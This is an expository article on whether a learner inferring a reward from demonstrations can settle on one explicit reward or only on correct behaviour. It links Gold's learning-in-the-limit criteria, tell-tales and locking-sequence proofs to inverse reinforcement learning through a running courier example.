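# Learning a goal from demonstrations: can a learner settle on one explicit reward, or only on correct behaviour?

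## Settling on a goal and behaving correctly: the question and its terms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a goal from demonstrations by a person or machine that already pursues it well. The goal takes the form of a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes. Learning in the limit is an older and more abstract theory of learning from examples, which E. Mark Gold set out in 1967. In Gold's theory, a learner receives an endless stream of examples of an unknown set and outputs a description of the set after each one. Specialists distinguish two kinds of success. In explanatory learning, the learner eventually settles on one correct description and never changes it. In behaviourally correct learning, every description from some point on is correct, but the learner may keep replacing one with another.

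The same distinction applies to inferred goals. Suppose that each evening a program receives the route a courier drove that day in one city, writes an account of the courier's goal, and uses it to predict the next route. After the first month, its prediction is right every day. Monday's account deducts one point for each minute on the road, and Tuesday's deducts two. Wednesday's goes back to one point a minute, but adds five points for entering the old town and deducts five for leaving it. The courier starts and ends each day outside the old town, so the five points cancel, and all three accounts favour the same routes. The program predicts correctly but never settles on one account of what the courier wants.

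Two separate obstacles could explain this. One is partial identifiability, meaning that no record of routes, however long, is enough to distinguish the three accounts. That alone does not force the program to rewrite its account, since it could keep Monday's, but it leaves open whether Monday's account is the courier's own. The other obstacle is computational. If an account can be any computer program, no algorithm can decide in general whether a new account picks out the same routes as the old one, and for some learning problems every algorithm that gets the behaviour right must, on some stream of examples, keep changing its account for ever.

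### Gold's model

Gold wanted a simple model of how children acquire a language. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) traces this motive to a claim from psycholinguistics, now contentious, that infants learn grammar only from positive examples, meaning sentences that belong to the language. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains the model's few parts one at a time.

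A language is any set of finite strings over a fixed finite alphabet. This definition does not involve grammar in the ordinary sense, so the strings could just as well encode a courier's routes. One language is the target, and the learner knows only that it comes from a certain class of languages. A text for the target is an endless list, in any order and with repetitions allowed, that contains every string of the target at least once and no other strings.

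The learner is a function that takes the part of the text seen so far and returns a hypothesis, a finite description such as a grammar or a program. A hypothesis is distinct from what it describes. In *Behaviorally Correct Learning from Informants*, Mohrin (2025) numbers all programs, writes W_e for the set of inputs on which program number e halts, and calls e a label for that set. Each such set has infinitely many labels, because adding a line that does nothing to a program gives a new program with the same behaviour. A learner makes a syntactic mind change when it moves from one label to another. The change is semantic only if the two labels stand for different sets.

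In Gold's sense, the learner succeeds on a text if, from some point on, its hypothesis is correct and never changes. To learn a target, it must succeed on every text for that target, and to learn a class, it must learn every target in the class. A single language is never hard to learn because, as Johnson points out, some function always guesses that language, whatever the data. The difficulty comes from having to tell the members of a class apart, and Gold proved that many natural classes cannot be learned from text alone.

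A learner can converge without knowing that it has. Suppose the class contains every finite set of routes, and the learner always guesses exactly the routes it has seen. If the courier uses three routes in all, the guess becomes right on the day the third one appears and stays right. The learner cannot tell that this has happened, because a courier with four routes could have produced the same record for a thousand days before driving the fourth. Convergence depends on the whole infinite sequence, and the learner only ever sees a finite part of it.

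Johnson lets the learner be any function, including uncomputable ones, while Mohrin requires an algorithm. This distinction helps identify why a class can't be learned. The problem lies in the data if no function can learn the class, and is computational if some function can but no algorithm can.

Gold also studied a richer kind of data, the informant, which lists every possible string and labels each one as belonging to the target or not. In Mohrin's notation the entries are pairs, (x, 1) for a member and (x, 0) for a non-member.

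### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to collect reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use as the common ground between machine learning and the part of economics that estimates people's preferences from their choices. The model has a set of states (for the courier, junctions) and, for each state, a set of actions (the exits from that junction). A transition rule p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability does not depend on anything earlier. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step, though many papers drop s′ and write R(s, a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count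 for less. Here, "environment" means all of this except the reward, roughly as in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

A policy π says which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probabilities. Its value from state s is the expected discounted sum

V_π(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ for the next, and so on. An optimal policy makes this sum as large as possible from every state.

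Suppose a courier can travel from the depot to a customer by the river road, with stretches of 4 and then 8 minutes, or by the hill road, with stretches of 6 and then 5. The reward is −1 per minute. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the river road is worth −4 − 0.9 × 8 = −11.2 and the hill road −6 − 0.9 × 5 = −10.5, so the best policy takes the hill road. With γ = 0.5, the values become −8 and −8.5, so the best policy takes the river road, even though the reward has not changed. Anyone who infers the reward from the choice of road therefore has to know or assume the discount factor.

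*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a mapping from a reward function to behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the inverse of that mapping, an idea it credits to Stuart Russell in 1998. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The task is to find the reward function that a policy optimises, given the policy and the environment in which it is optimal. Two of their three algorithms start from the complete policy. The third uses only a finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of states and actions), which they considered the more realistic case.

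Ng and Russell recognized that more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. They proposed choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it still chooses among rewards that all fit, and it adds no evidence about which of them the demonstrator has.

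Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two motives for inferring a reward when a program could copy the actions directly. Sometimes people want to know the reward for its own sake, as when they try to find out someone's preferences. At other times they want the reward only as a means to a good policy. A reward that changes every night might do no harm if people only want a good policy, but it is close to useless if they want to know the reward itself.

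Even a stable reward may be hard to interpret. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, but its reward function had 360 million parameters.

### The two problems side by side

| | Learning in the limit | Inverse reinforcement learning |
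|---|---|---|
| Data | a text: strings of the target | demonstrations: actions taken in states |
| Hypothesis | a grammar or program | a reward function |
| What the hypothesis describes | the set of strings it picks out | the behaviour that is optimal under it |
| What the learner takes for granted | the class of possible targets | the environment, the discount factor and how the demonstrator plans |
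| What complete data determine | the target set, though not one program for it | the behaviour shown, though usually not the reward |

The correspondence in the table comes mainly from comparing the two fields' definitions. The two literatures seldom cite each other, and a short search of preprints and the web found no paper that asks directly whether an inferred reward settles in Gold's sense, though one may exist. The closest work it found was Mahadevan's *Universal Imitation Games* (2024), which uses category theory to study learners who imitate teachers. Mahadevan contrasts Gold's passive learning from observation with learning by experiment, which he takes to include reinforcement learning. This is a different comparison from the one between inferred programs and inferred rewards. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) does cite both Gold and a survey of learning from demonstrations.

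The last row of the table shows the main difference. A complete text contains exactly the members of the target set, so it determines that set. Many programs describe the set, but in Gold's theory any of them is a correct answer. A complete record of behaviour is consistent with many rewards, and which one the learner settles on may matter a great deal.

Demonstrations differ from a text in other ways too. A text eventually includes every positive example, but a courier may never enter the northern suburbs, and then no demonstration shows what the courier would do there. Ties can also leave optimal actions out of the data. If two exits are equally good and the courier always takes the left one, taking the right exit is also optimal but never appears.

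In a small environment, however, the computational obstacle disappears. A city with ten junctions and two exits from each allows only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies that pick a fixed exit at every junction. Once the program has seen a courier who follows one of these policies at all ten junctions, it knows the policy and can adopt a reward that gives 1 point for each exit the courier takes and 0 for any other. The courier's policy is optimal under this reward, so the program has settled for good on an explicit reward, though one that merely copies the behaviour. Harder cases require a larger setting, such as one where behaviour can depend on an unlimited past or hypotheses can be arbitrary programs.

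### Why demonstrations are positive examples

A demonstration records what someone did. It contains no entries of the form (x, 0), so it doesn't list the roads the courier must not take. By the definitions above, it is part of a text rather than an informant.

Johnson illustrates a well-known weakness of text with a child learning English. Suppose the child settles on a language that contains all of English and also sentences like "Kicked Mary the boy". Every English sentence the child hears fits this larger language, so positive examples alone never expose the mistake. The exact counterpart for rewards is the zero reward of Ng and Russell. It amounts to the hypothesis that every road is acceptable, so no drive the courier makes can refute it.

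If the courier always takes the same exit at a given junction, a positive example also supplies a negative one, because seeing the courier take the left exit shows that the courier does not take the right. This is why the ten-junction city was so easy. But the inference requires the extra assumption that there is one action per state, and it shows only that the right exit is not taken. The right exit might be just as good as the left, be a minute slower, or lead off a collapsed bridge. To conclude that it is forbidden, or even that it is worse than the left, the learner needs an assumption about how the courier chooses. For junctions the courier never reaches, the learner has no evidence.

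### Three meanings of a correct reward

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse asks which methods are sure to converge to a good reward function, and names IRL among the candidates. This is very nearly Gold's question. The answer depends on what "good" means, and it could mean at least three things.

A reward is correct in the observed environment if whoever optimises it there behaves as the demonstrator does. The copying reward from the ten-junction city is correct in this sense, and so is a reward of −1 per minute when minutes are what the courier cares about.

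A reward can be correct in every environment, so that it still gives the right behaviour after the roads change. In the depot example with γ = 0.9, if roadworks lengthen the second stretch of the hill road from 5 minutes to 9, the hill road is worth −6 − 0.9 × 9 = −14.1 under the time-based reward, against −11.2 for the river road. An agent with that reward switches to the river road. An agent with the copying reward stays on the hill road, because that reward still gives points for taking it. Economists estimate preferences largely to predict behaviour in such cases. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market, where the tax on new cars had long been among the world's highest and had varied little. Past behaviour alone could not show how buyers would respond to a lower tax, but the economists could compute a prediction from estimated preferences.

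Another test is whether the learned reward is the demonstrator's own. This is stricter than the previous test in one respect, because doubling a reward changes no behaviour in any environment but still yields a different function. For most purposes that difference doesn't matter. A more serious problem arises when the demonstrator plans badly. If a courier wants to save time but misjudges the traffic, the courier's reward is −1 per minute, but an agent that optimises it will not reproduce the courier's routes. The demonstrator's own reward can therefore fail the first test, if that test means matching what the demonstrator did. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) attributes the difficulty to having to infer two unobserved things at once, the reward and the planner, meaning the method that connects the reward with behaviour.

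In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a milder case in which the demonstrator acts poorly at first and improves. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The comparison with text also fits this demonstrator less well, because the early mistakes are examples from outside the target, which Gold's texts never contain.

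### Three levels of success

How much the learner must produce is a separate question from what makes a reward correct. The least demanding level is valid actions, where everything the learner does or proposes from some point on is acceptable. The learner need not be able to say what else would be acceptable. In the courier example, it would have to suggest new routes that the courier would also accept, since repeating old ones would be too easy to count. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan gave Gold's model a goal of this kind in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), where the learner must produce strings of the target that it has not yet seen but never has to identify the target.

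Behaviourally correct learning is a stricter criterion that requires a complete, correct description at every step. Each evening's account must specify exactly the right behaviour, including behaviour nobody has yet seen, though its wording may change from one evening to the next. This is enough for prediction, but it is awkward for an inspector who wants to approve the courier's goal before a fleet of vans adopts it. The inspector gets a new document every day and may have no general method for checking that it means the same as the previous day's.

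At the explanatory level, the learner eventually settles on one description of the goal. An inspector can then read a description that will not change again, but there may be no way of knowing that the last change has already happened, as with the courier's fourth route.

A learner can do well on one scale and badly on the other. The program that adopts the copying reward settles on one description, but that description is wrong as soon as the roads change. Another program watches a courier who cares only about time, and alternates for ever between −1 and −2 points per minute. It never settles, but both of its descriptions give the right behaviour in every city.

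## Five criteria of successful learning, from strictest to loosest

An inspector has only two descriptions to read if the program alternates between −1 and −2 points per minute, but endlessly many if it writes a new one every evening. Learning theory counts these as different degrees of success. It also has a criterion for eventually settling on one correct description, and two stricter than that, which makes five in all. Each looser criterion makes strictly more classes learnable than the one before, and a single example class is enough to prove this at each step.

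### The definitions

The definitions follow *Learnability and Positive Equivalence Relations* (Belanger, Gao and colleagues, 2020). A learner M is an algorithm that takes any finite sequence of examples and returns either a program number or "?", meaning that it has no hypothesis yet. For a text T, T[n] is the first n entries and M(T[n]) is what the learner returns after reading them. As before, program number e is a hypothesis for W_e, the set of inputs on which program e halts. M learns a class under a criterion if that criterion's condition in the table holds for every language L in the class and every text T for L.

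| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Finite (Fin) | M returns "?" up to some point, then a hypothesis e with W_e = L, and the same e ever after |
| Confident (Conf) | the condition for Ex holds, and M also converges on every text for any set of numbers, inside the class or outside it |
| Explanatory (Ex) | for some n, M(T[n]) is a hypothesis for L, and M(T[j]) = M(T[n]) for all j ≥ n |
| Vacillatory (Vac) | the condition for BC holds, and M outputs only finitely many different hypotheses on T |
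| Behaviourally correct (BC) | for some n, M(T[j]) is a hypothesis for L for all j ≥ n |

Everything learnable under one criterion is also learnable under the looser ones. A finite learner becomes confident if it repeats its first hypothesis whatever comes next. An explanatory learner changes its mind only finitely often on a text for a target, so it is also vacillatory. The other two inclusions are part of the definitions. The chain is therefore

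Fin ⊂ Conf ⊂ Ex ⊂ Vac ⊂ BC,

and what remains is to show that every inclusion is strict.

The steps from Fin to Conf and from Conf to Ex come from the data and apply to any learner, computable or not. The steps from Ex to Vac and from Vac to BC exist only because learners must be computable. A learner without that limit could replace each hypothesis with the smallest program number that describes the same set. Once its hypotheses were all correct, they would all be the same number, so every behaviourally correct learner would become explanatory. No algorithm can make this replacement, because no algorithm can tell in general whether two programs describe the same set.

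### Committing once, or revising once

The class containing only {0} and {0, 1} can be learned confidently but not finitely. Let 0 be the river road and 1 the hill road, so that {0} describes a courier who takes only the river road and {0, 1} one who takes both. A finite learner that reads 0, 0, 0, … must commit to {0} at some point, because the target may be {0} and a 1 may never appear. If a 1 then appears, the target is {0, 1}, but the learner cannot revise its answer. A confident learner can guess {0} until a 1 appears and {0, 1} from then on, so it changes its mind at most once on any text.

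Belanger and colleagues point out that each target in a finitely learnable class must have a finite set of examples that no other target contains in full, so one target can never lie inside another. The ten-junction city meets this condition, and the learner also knows when it has finished. Most demonstrated goals do not meet it, because a lenient courier may do everything a strict one does and more.

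### Settling on every text

The class of all finite sets of numbers separates confident from explanatory learning. The learner that guesses exactly the set it has seen so far is explanatory for this class, but it isn't confident, because it changes its hypothesis at every step on the text 0, 1, 2, 3, … for ℕ, the set of all natural numbers.

No explanatory learner for the finite sets can also learn ℕ. Let M be any explanatory learner for the finite sets, and feed it 0, 0, 0, … . If the zeros continued forever, they would form a text for {0}, so M must output a hypothesis for {0} after finitely many of them. Then switch to 1, 1, 1, … until M outputs a hypothesis for {0, 1}, then switch to 2, and so on. The full sequence contains every natural number, so it is a text for ℕ. On this text, M outputs hypotheses for the different sets {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2}, …, so it never settles on one.

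The construction uses only the sets {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, so even this much smaller class cannot be learned confidently. It also shows that adding ℕ to the class would make it unlearnable under all five criteria, because infinitely many of M's hypotheses on a text for ℕ would describe finite sets. Dana Angluin later gave the general condition for such failures in terms of finite subsets called tell-tales.

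Confidence matters when a demonstrator fits none of the goals the learner considers, because a confident learner would still settle on an answer, although a wrong one. Belanger and colleagues also study a weaker property, which requires the learner to converge on every text whose examples all belong to some target, even if the text omits part of that target. They suggest this would be useful when noise removes some of the data. The learner for the finite sets has this property, because a finite set with some members missing is still finite.

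Other explanatory learners can lose convergence as well as accuracy when a demonstration has gaps. One example is the class that contains ℕ and every finite run of even numbers {0, 2, …, 2n}. A learner can guess the shortest run that covers the examples until it sees an odd number, and then guess ℕ. This works on every complete text. But if the target is ℕ and the odd numbers are missing from the record, the switching construction can work with even numbers alone. For every learner of this class, it produces a record on which the learner changes its mind endlessly.

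### More than one final hypothesis

A vacillatory learner may end up switching forever among a few correct hypotheses. In *The Power of Vacillation in Language Learning*, Case (1996) proved that for each n, some class can be learned with up to n + 1 correct final hypotheses but not with up to n, even if each of those n may make finitely many mistakes.

*U-shaped learning may be necessary* (Carlucci, Case and colleagues, 2004) describes classes that separate n + 1 from n. These classes rely on the fact that a number can be both an example and the number of a program. For n = 1, the class contains every set whose two smallest members include the number of a program for that set. It is as if every courier's van carried two route manuals, at least one of them correct, and the learner could read both.

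Once the learner has seen the two smallest members, p and q, it has two candidate programs. Each time a new example arrives, it runs both a little longer and compares the set each has accepted so far with the examples seen so far. A candidate's score is how far up the number line the two sets agree, and the learner outputs the candidate with the higher score. A correct program's score grows without limit, while a wrong program's score eventually gets stuck at a number the program is wrong about. From some point on, the learner therefore outputs only correct programs, but if both are correct, it may switch between them for ever.

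The data never refute p for certain, so the learner cannot rely on keeping p until they do. If p accepts a number that is missing from the text so far, that number may still appear. If the text contains a number that p has not accepted, p may accept it after running longer. Case proved that no other method avoids this difficulty.

Carlucci and colleagues show that learning with up to b final hypotheses is equivalent to learning with a team of b learners, where every member settles on one hypothesis for each text for a target, and at least one member's hypothesis is correct. A vacillating learner can be converted into a team by sorting its b most recent hypotheses by size and assigning one to each member in order. Applying the scoring method above to the team's answers converts the team back into a vacillating learner. An inspector could therefore have a fixed set of b documents, at least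 one of them correct, with no label showing which.

Another drawback of vacillation is that it extends what can be learned only if the learner sometimes abandons a correct hypothesis for a wrong one and later recovers. Psychologists call this pattern U-shaped learning, and children show it when they say "spoke", later "speaked", and finally "spoke" again. Carlucci and colleagues proved that if a vacillatory learner never abandons a correct hypothesis for a wrong one, an explanatory learner can learn the same class. The explanatory learner lists the vacillatory learner's hypotheses in the order in which each first appeared, and always outputs the latest addition. The list is finite, so this output settles. Some correct hypothesis e recurs forever, and the last addition is either e or a hypothesis first adopted after e. Either way it is correct, because the vacillatory learner never moves from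 a correct hypothesis to a wrong one.

So on some text for one of Case's sets, every vacillatory learner must drop a correct hypothesis and return to it later. This is worse for an inspector than a change of wording, because a document that was correct when the inspector approved it may be replaced by a wrong one. If a class can be learned with two final hypotheses, some behaviourally correct learner can avoid such relapses by using infinitely many hypotheses. For some classes that can be learned with three, no behaviourally correct learner can avoid them, even with infinitely many hypotheses.

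All this depends on having only positive examples. Aschenbach, Kötzing and Seidel (2018), in *Learning from Informants*, show that when the data also label non-members, a learner allowed any finite number of final hypotheses can learn no more than a learner allowed one. Their learner collects every hypothesis that the vacillating learner has output and discards those it has found to accept a labelled non-member. It then outputs one program for the union of the rest. The collection is finite, so it and the union program eventually stop changing. Every hypothesis that accepts too much is discarded at some point, and those that accept too little don't affect the union, because it also contains a correct hypothesis. The method fails with positive examples alone, because there are no labelled non-members to rule out hypotheses that accept too much.

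### Correct for ever without settling

The last step, from vacillatory to behaviourally correct learning, bears most directly on inferred goals, and its proof is short. It uses the halting set K, the set of all numbers e such that program number e halts on input e. An algorithm can list K by running every program on its own number in parallel and listing the numbers of those that halt. No algorithm can list the complement of K. If one could, we could decide whether any e is in K by running both algorithms until one of them listed e, but this version of the halting problem is undecidable.

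The class consists of all sets K ∪ {x}, where x is any number. If x is in K, then K ∪ {x} is K itself. Otherwise it is K plus one extra number.

A behaviourally correct learner for this class always conjectures "K plus everything seen so far". If D is the finite set of examples seen, the learner outputs a program that halts on input y if y is in D or if program y halts on y. When the target is K, the hypothesis is correct from the beginning. When the target is K ∪ {x} with x outside K, the hypothesis is wrong until x appears in the text and correct from then on. The learner therefore makes at most one semantic mind change. But D grows with each new example, so the learner makes syntactic mind changes forever. Removing numbers from D once their programs have halted would not stop these changes, because new numbers keep arriving before their programs have had time to halt.

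The proof that no algorithm can settle uses locking sequences, a tool from Lenore and Manuel Blum's 1975 work. A locking sequence for a learner M on a language L is a finite sequence σ of members of L such that M(σ) is a correct hypothesis for L and no further data from L changes it. Formally, the second condition is that M(στ) = M(σ) for every finite sequence τ of members of L, where στ is σ followed by τ.

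If M explanatorily learns L, it has a locking sequence on L. Suppose that after every finite sequence from L, some further members of L made M change its hypothesis. Then we could build a text for L by listing each member in turn and following it with members that cause a change. M would never settle on this text, which contradicts the assumption that M learns L. So there is a finite sequence σ from L after which no further members of L change M's hypothesis. That hypothesis is correct, because σ begins a text for L and M learns L from every text.

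Suppose M explanatorily learns every set K ∪ {x}. Then it learns K, so it has a locking sequence σ on K. For any number x, we can show M the sequence σ, then x, then members of K.

- If x is in K, then M has seen only members of K, so its hypothesis stays at M(σ).
- If x is outside K, and the members of K continue until all have appeared, M is reading a text for K ∪ {x}. It must eventually abandon M(σ), which describes only K.

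So x is outside K exactly when some finite sequence τ of members of K gives M(σxτ) ≠ M(σ). An algorithm can list K and run M, so it can search for such a τ. Running this search for all x in parallel would list the complement of K, which is impossible, so no such M exists.

The argument extends to vacillatory learners with one change. Carlucci and colleagues present this version, for the slightly larger class that allows any finite number of exceptions. A finite set F of hypotheses for K replaces the single hypothesis M(σ), with σ and F chosen so that M's output stays inside F whatever members of K follow σ. If no such σ and F existed, one could build a text for K on which M outputs infinitely many hypotheses, or a wrong one infinitely often. M never leaves F if x is in K, but must eventually leave it if x is outside K, since nothing in F describes K ∪ {x}. The same search would therefore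 again list the complement of K.

The obstacle here is purely computational, because no algorithm can decide whether a given number belongs to K. A learner that could do so would guess K until it saw a number outside K, then add that number to its guess, with at most one mind change.

Behaviourally correct learners have weaker locking sequences, after which the hypotheses may change but stay correct whatever further members of the target arrive. In the class above, any sequence from K ∪ {x} that contains the exception x is one. Every language the learner learns has such a sequence, but a particular text for that language may not contain one (Doskoč 2023, *Mapping Restrictions in Behaviourally Correct Learning*). On such a text the learner is correct from some point on, even though at every point some other members of the target could have come next and led it to another wrong hypothesis.

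### The same example as permitted actions

Suppose a computing centre permits any program that eventually stops when given its own number as input. It may also permit one exception, such as a monitoring program meant to run for ever. An assistant reads the log of programs the operator has started, in which every permitted program eventually appears. The assistant infers a reward of 1 point for starting a permitted program and 0 for starting any other.

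The assistant's account is "programs that stop, plus programs 12, 40, 77, …", where the list contains every program in the log so far. From the day the monitoring program appears in the log, the account permits exactly the right programs. But the list keeps growing, and at any moment it may contain programs that have not stopped yet. An inspector can therefore never tell from the account whether the centre makes an exception, or for which program. The proof above shows that no better-designed assistant could be guaranteed to settle on one account, or even on a finite set of accounts.

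### Hypotheses that people can inspect

The inspector could also complain that the assistant's account can confirm that a program is permitted, once the program has stopped, but can never confirm that one is forbidden. A usable reward function should return a number for any step someone asks about. The closest equivalent in learning theory is a decision procedure, a program that halts on every input and answers yes or no.

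The gap between Ex and BC remains when hypotheses must be decision procedures. The sets K ∪ {x} can't show this, because they have no decision procedures. In *Learning Languages with Decidable Hypotheses*, Berger, Böther and colleagues (2020) construct a class of decidable sets that does. For every set in the class, some single learner eventually outputs only correct decision procedures, but no learner settles on one correct decision procedure for each set.

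The successful learner in the proof outputs the largest number it has seen and treats it as a program. To defeat a rival learner that is supposed to settle, the proof builds a sequence of examples in stages. Each stage takes two new numbers, a and b, and tests the rival on the continuations a, a, a, … and b, b, b, …. As soon as the rival changes its hypothesis on one of them, the construction keeps that continuation and starts the next stage.

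If every stage ends, the rival changes its hypothesis infinitely often on a text for an infinite set. If some stage never ends, the rival has the same hypothesis for two different finite sets, one with a and one with b, so it fails on at least one of them. A standard theorem about programs that refer to their own numbers lets us choose the fresh numbers so that each is itself a suitable decision procedure, so from some point on, the largest number seen is always a correct hypothesis.

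Requiring decision procedures also reduces what a learner can learn. Berger and colleagues find classes of decidable sets for which a learner can settle on a program that accepts exactly the members, but not on one that also rejects the non-members. Learners can learn even less if every hypothesis they output on a text for a target must be a decision procedure, including the early wrong ones, and less still if this rule applies on any data. A decision procedure must also give an answer for each non-member, and the constructions in these proofs can contradict those answers.

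A decision procedure is an improvement for the inspector because it gives an answer about any single action, but it does not help much in comparing one day's document with the next. Testing two decision procedures on one action after another will eventually reveal any difference between them, but no algorithm can confirm in general that they agree on every action. Nor can an algorithm check in general that a program is a decision procedure.

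### Labelled examples

If the operator at the computing centre also logged refusals, the assistant could settle on one account. For each program number x, an algorithm can write a second program x′, with a different number, that ignores its own input and runs program x on x. Then x′ is in K exactly when x is, so if the operator permits x but refuses x′, x must be the exception. The assistant can keep the account "programs that stop" until it finds such a pair in the log, then add x and never change its account again.

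Even with labels, some classes can be learned only by learners that do not always settle on one hypothesis. Aschenbach and colleagues found such a class, rather like K ∪ {x}. Each member is a decidable set whose smallest element is a program number for that set, plus at most one extra number larger than the smallest element. A learner can read the program off the smallest element and add the first example that the program has not yet accepted. This learner is eventually always right, but no algorithm settles on a correct hypothesis for each member of the class. Mohrin proves the same separation more directly, using a learner that treats the largest positive example as a program. The proof that no learner can settle uses the two-way argument described above, in which a learner assumed to settle either changes its mind endlessly or gives one hypothesis for two different sets.

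Labels do remove the obstacle for an indexed family, which is a list of sets with one algorithm that decides membership in all of them. The learner guesses the first set on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. It changes its guess only when a label contradicts it, and it never moves past the target, so it settles on the first place the target appears in the list.

Because a behaviourally correct learner doesn't have to settle on a final description, it can always agree with the data it has seen. When learning from positive examples, it can add all of them to each hypothesis, which doesn't change what a correct hypothesis describes. An explanatory learner can't rely on this method because it must settle on one description, and the wording changes with every new example. As Doskoč recounts, Jānis Bārzdiņš showed in the 1970s that for some classes an explanatory learner must sometimes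 output hypotheses that contradict its data.

Mohrin proves a corresponding result for labelled examples. Every class that is behaviourally correctly learnable from them has a learner whose hypotheses always agree with the labels so far. This learner also never removes a number from a hypothesis while that hypothesis is consistent with the labels. It merges its current hypothesis with its earlier ones and stops using any hypothesis that conflicts with a label.

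### Interchangeable examples

In many settings, some examples are interchangeable. Two routes may differ only in which side of a square the courier drives along, and two formulas may be provably equivalent. Belanger and colleagues study learning when a positive equivalence relation groups the examples. "Positive" means an algorithm can list all pairs of equivalent examples, though it need not be able to confirm that two examples are not equivalent. Each target must contain all or none of each group. The relation has infinitely many groups, and the class of targets is infinite.

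For every relation, they find one class that is explanatorily but not confidently learnable, another that is behaviourally correctly but not explanatorily learnable, and another that is behaviourally correctly but not vacillatorily learnable. So however the examples are grouped, some classes can be learned behaviourally correctly even though no learner always settles on a single correct hypothesis.

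For one specially built relation, every vacillatorily learnable class is also explanatorily learnable, and no class is confidently learnable. Under this relation, a program's number limits what it can describe. If program n describes a set made up of whole groups, that set lies within the first n groups, consists of exactly the first m groups for some m ≥ n, or contains everything. A vacillatory learner outputs only finitely many program numbers, so the largest number it has output eventually stops changing at some n. A second learner can use this n to settle on one guess. If a group beyond the first n has appeared, it guesses the shortest initial run of groups that fits the text. Otherwise, it guesses the groups seen so far.

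These results cover equivalent examples, not equivalent hypotheses, so they give no method for recognising that −1 and −2 points per minute amount to the same goal. If we treated all hypotheses that describe the same set as one, Ex and BC would be identical by definition, but this would not give the learner a way to tell which hypotheses describe the same set.

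## When positive examples are enough

In an indexed family of targets, one algorithm can decide membership in every target. A learner given labelled examples can settle on a correct description of any target in such a family. A learner given only positive examples can learn to behave correctly if and only if every target has a tell-tale, which is a finite set of its examples that no smaller target inside it also contains. For the learner to settle on one description as well, an algorithm must be able to list each target's tell-tale.

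Suppose delivery sites are numbered 0, 1, 2, … without end, and each demonstration finishes at a site the courier finds acceptable. The goal is either to reach a site on some finite list or to reach any site at all. The corresponding reward is 1 for finishing at an acceptable site and 0 otherwise. The record of final sites is a text for the set of acceptable sites.

### Gold's theorem

Gold proved that a class of sets cannot be learned from text, meaning from positive examples alone, if it contains every finite set and at least one infinite set.

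The switching construction for ℕ proves this for any infinite set L. We list the members of L as a₀, a₁, a₂, … and show the learner a₀ until it outputs a hypothesis for {a₀}, then a₁ until it outputs one for {a₀, a₁}, and so on. On the resulting text for L, the learner outputs infinitely many hypotheses that describe finite sets, so it fails on L even by the BC standard. The proof also holds for learners that aren't algorithms, so the obstacle lies in the data.

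The theorem applies broadly. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles note in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (2007) that it rules out learning the class of all regular languages from positive examples. Regular languages are the sets that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

Learning can still fail when examples arrive in random order instead of the order designed to mislead that the proof uses. Angluin showed in 1988 that, for classes like Gold's, every learner has some target, and some probability distribution over that target's members, on which the learner fails to settle correctly with probability at least 1/3. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) strengthens this result by showing that, with at least the same probability, the learner's hypotheses are wrong infinitely often.

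Negative examples help because a learner with labelled data can guess L until a label contradicts it, and from then on guess the set of positive examples seen so far. Since L is infinite, a finite target must leave out some members of L, and one of these must eventually appear with the label "non-member". In the delivery problem, a single refused site shows that the courier does not accept every site.

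### Tell-tales

A text can't refute a guess L that contains the whole target and more, as with the child who accepts "Kicked Mary the boy". To avoid such guesses, the learner can wait for a tell-tale before committing to L. A tell-tale for L is a finite set T of members of L such that no target in the class contains T and lies strictly inside L. Once all of T has appeared, a target that lies inside L can only be L itself, so the learner can commit to L without the risk of guessing too large a set.

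Angluin's 1980 paper states two conditions on an indexed family:

- **Condition 2:** every target has a tell-tale.
- **Condition 1:** there is an algorithm that, given a target's position in the family, lists the members of a tell-tale for it.

The algorithm in Condition 1 has to list a finite set, but it need not announce when the list is complete.

A finite target is its own tell-tale. If the targets are the sets "every number except j", none lies inside another, so any single member of a target is a tell-tale for it. A tell-tale therefore need not identify its target, since many other targets may contain the same number. In Gold's class, the infinite set has no tell-tale because every finite subset of it is also a target.

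A class can fail Condition 2 without containing any finite sets. Lange, Grieser and Zeugmann (2005), in *Inductive Inference of Approximations for Recursive Concepts*, give an example that amounts to "any site" together with "any site except k" for each k. Any finite set of sites proposed as a tell-tale for "any site" leaves out some k, so "any site except k" contains the whole set. A learner that always guesses "any site" is wrong about at most one site, and whether that matters depends on why the courier avoids it. *The tolerant learning hierarchy for c.e. sets* (2026) proves a version of the tell-tale theorem for looser standards of this kind, which require a hypothesis only to be equivalent to the target in some chosen sense.

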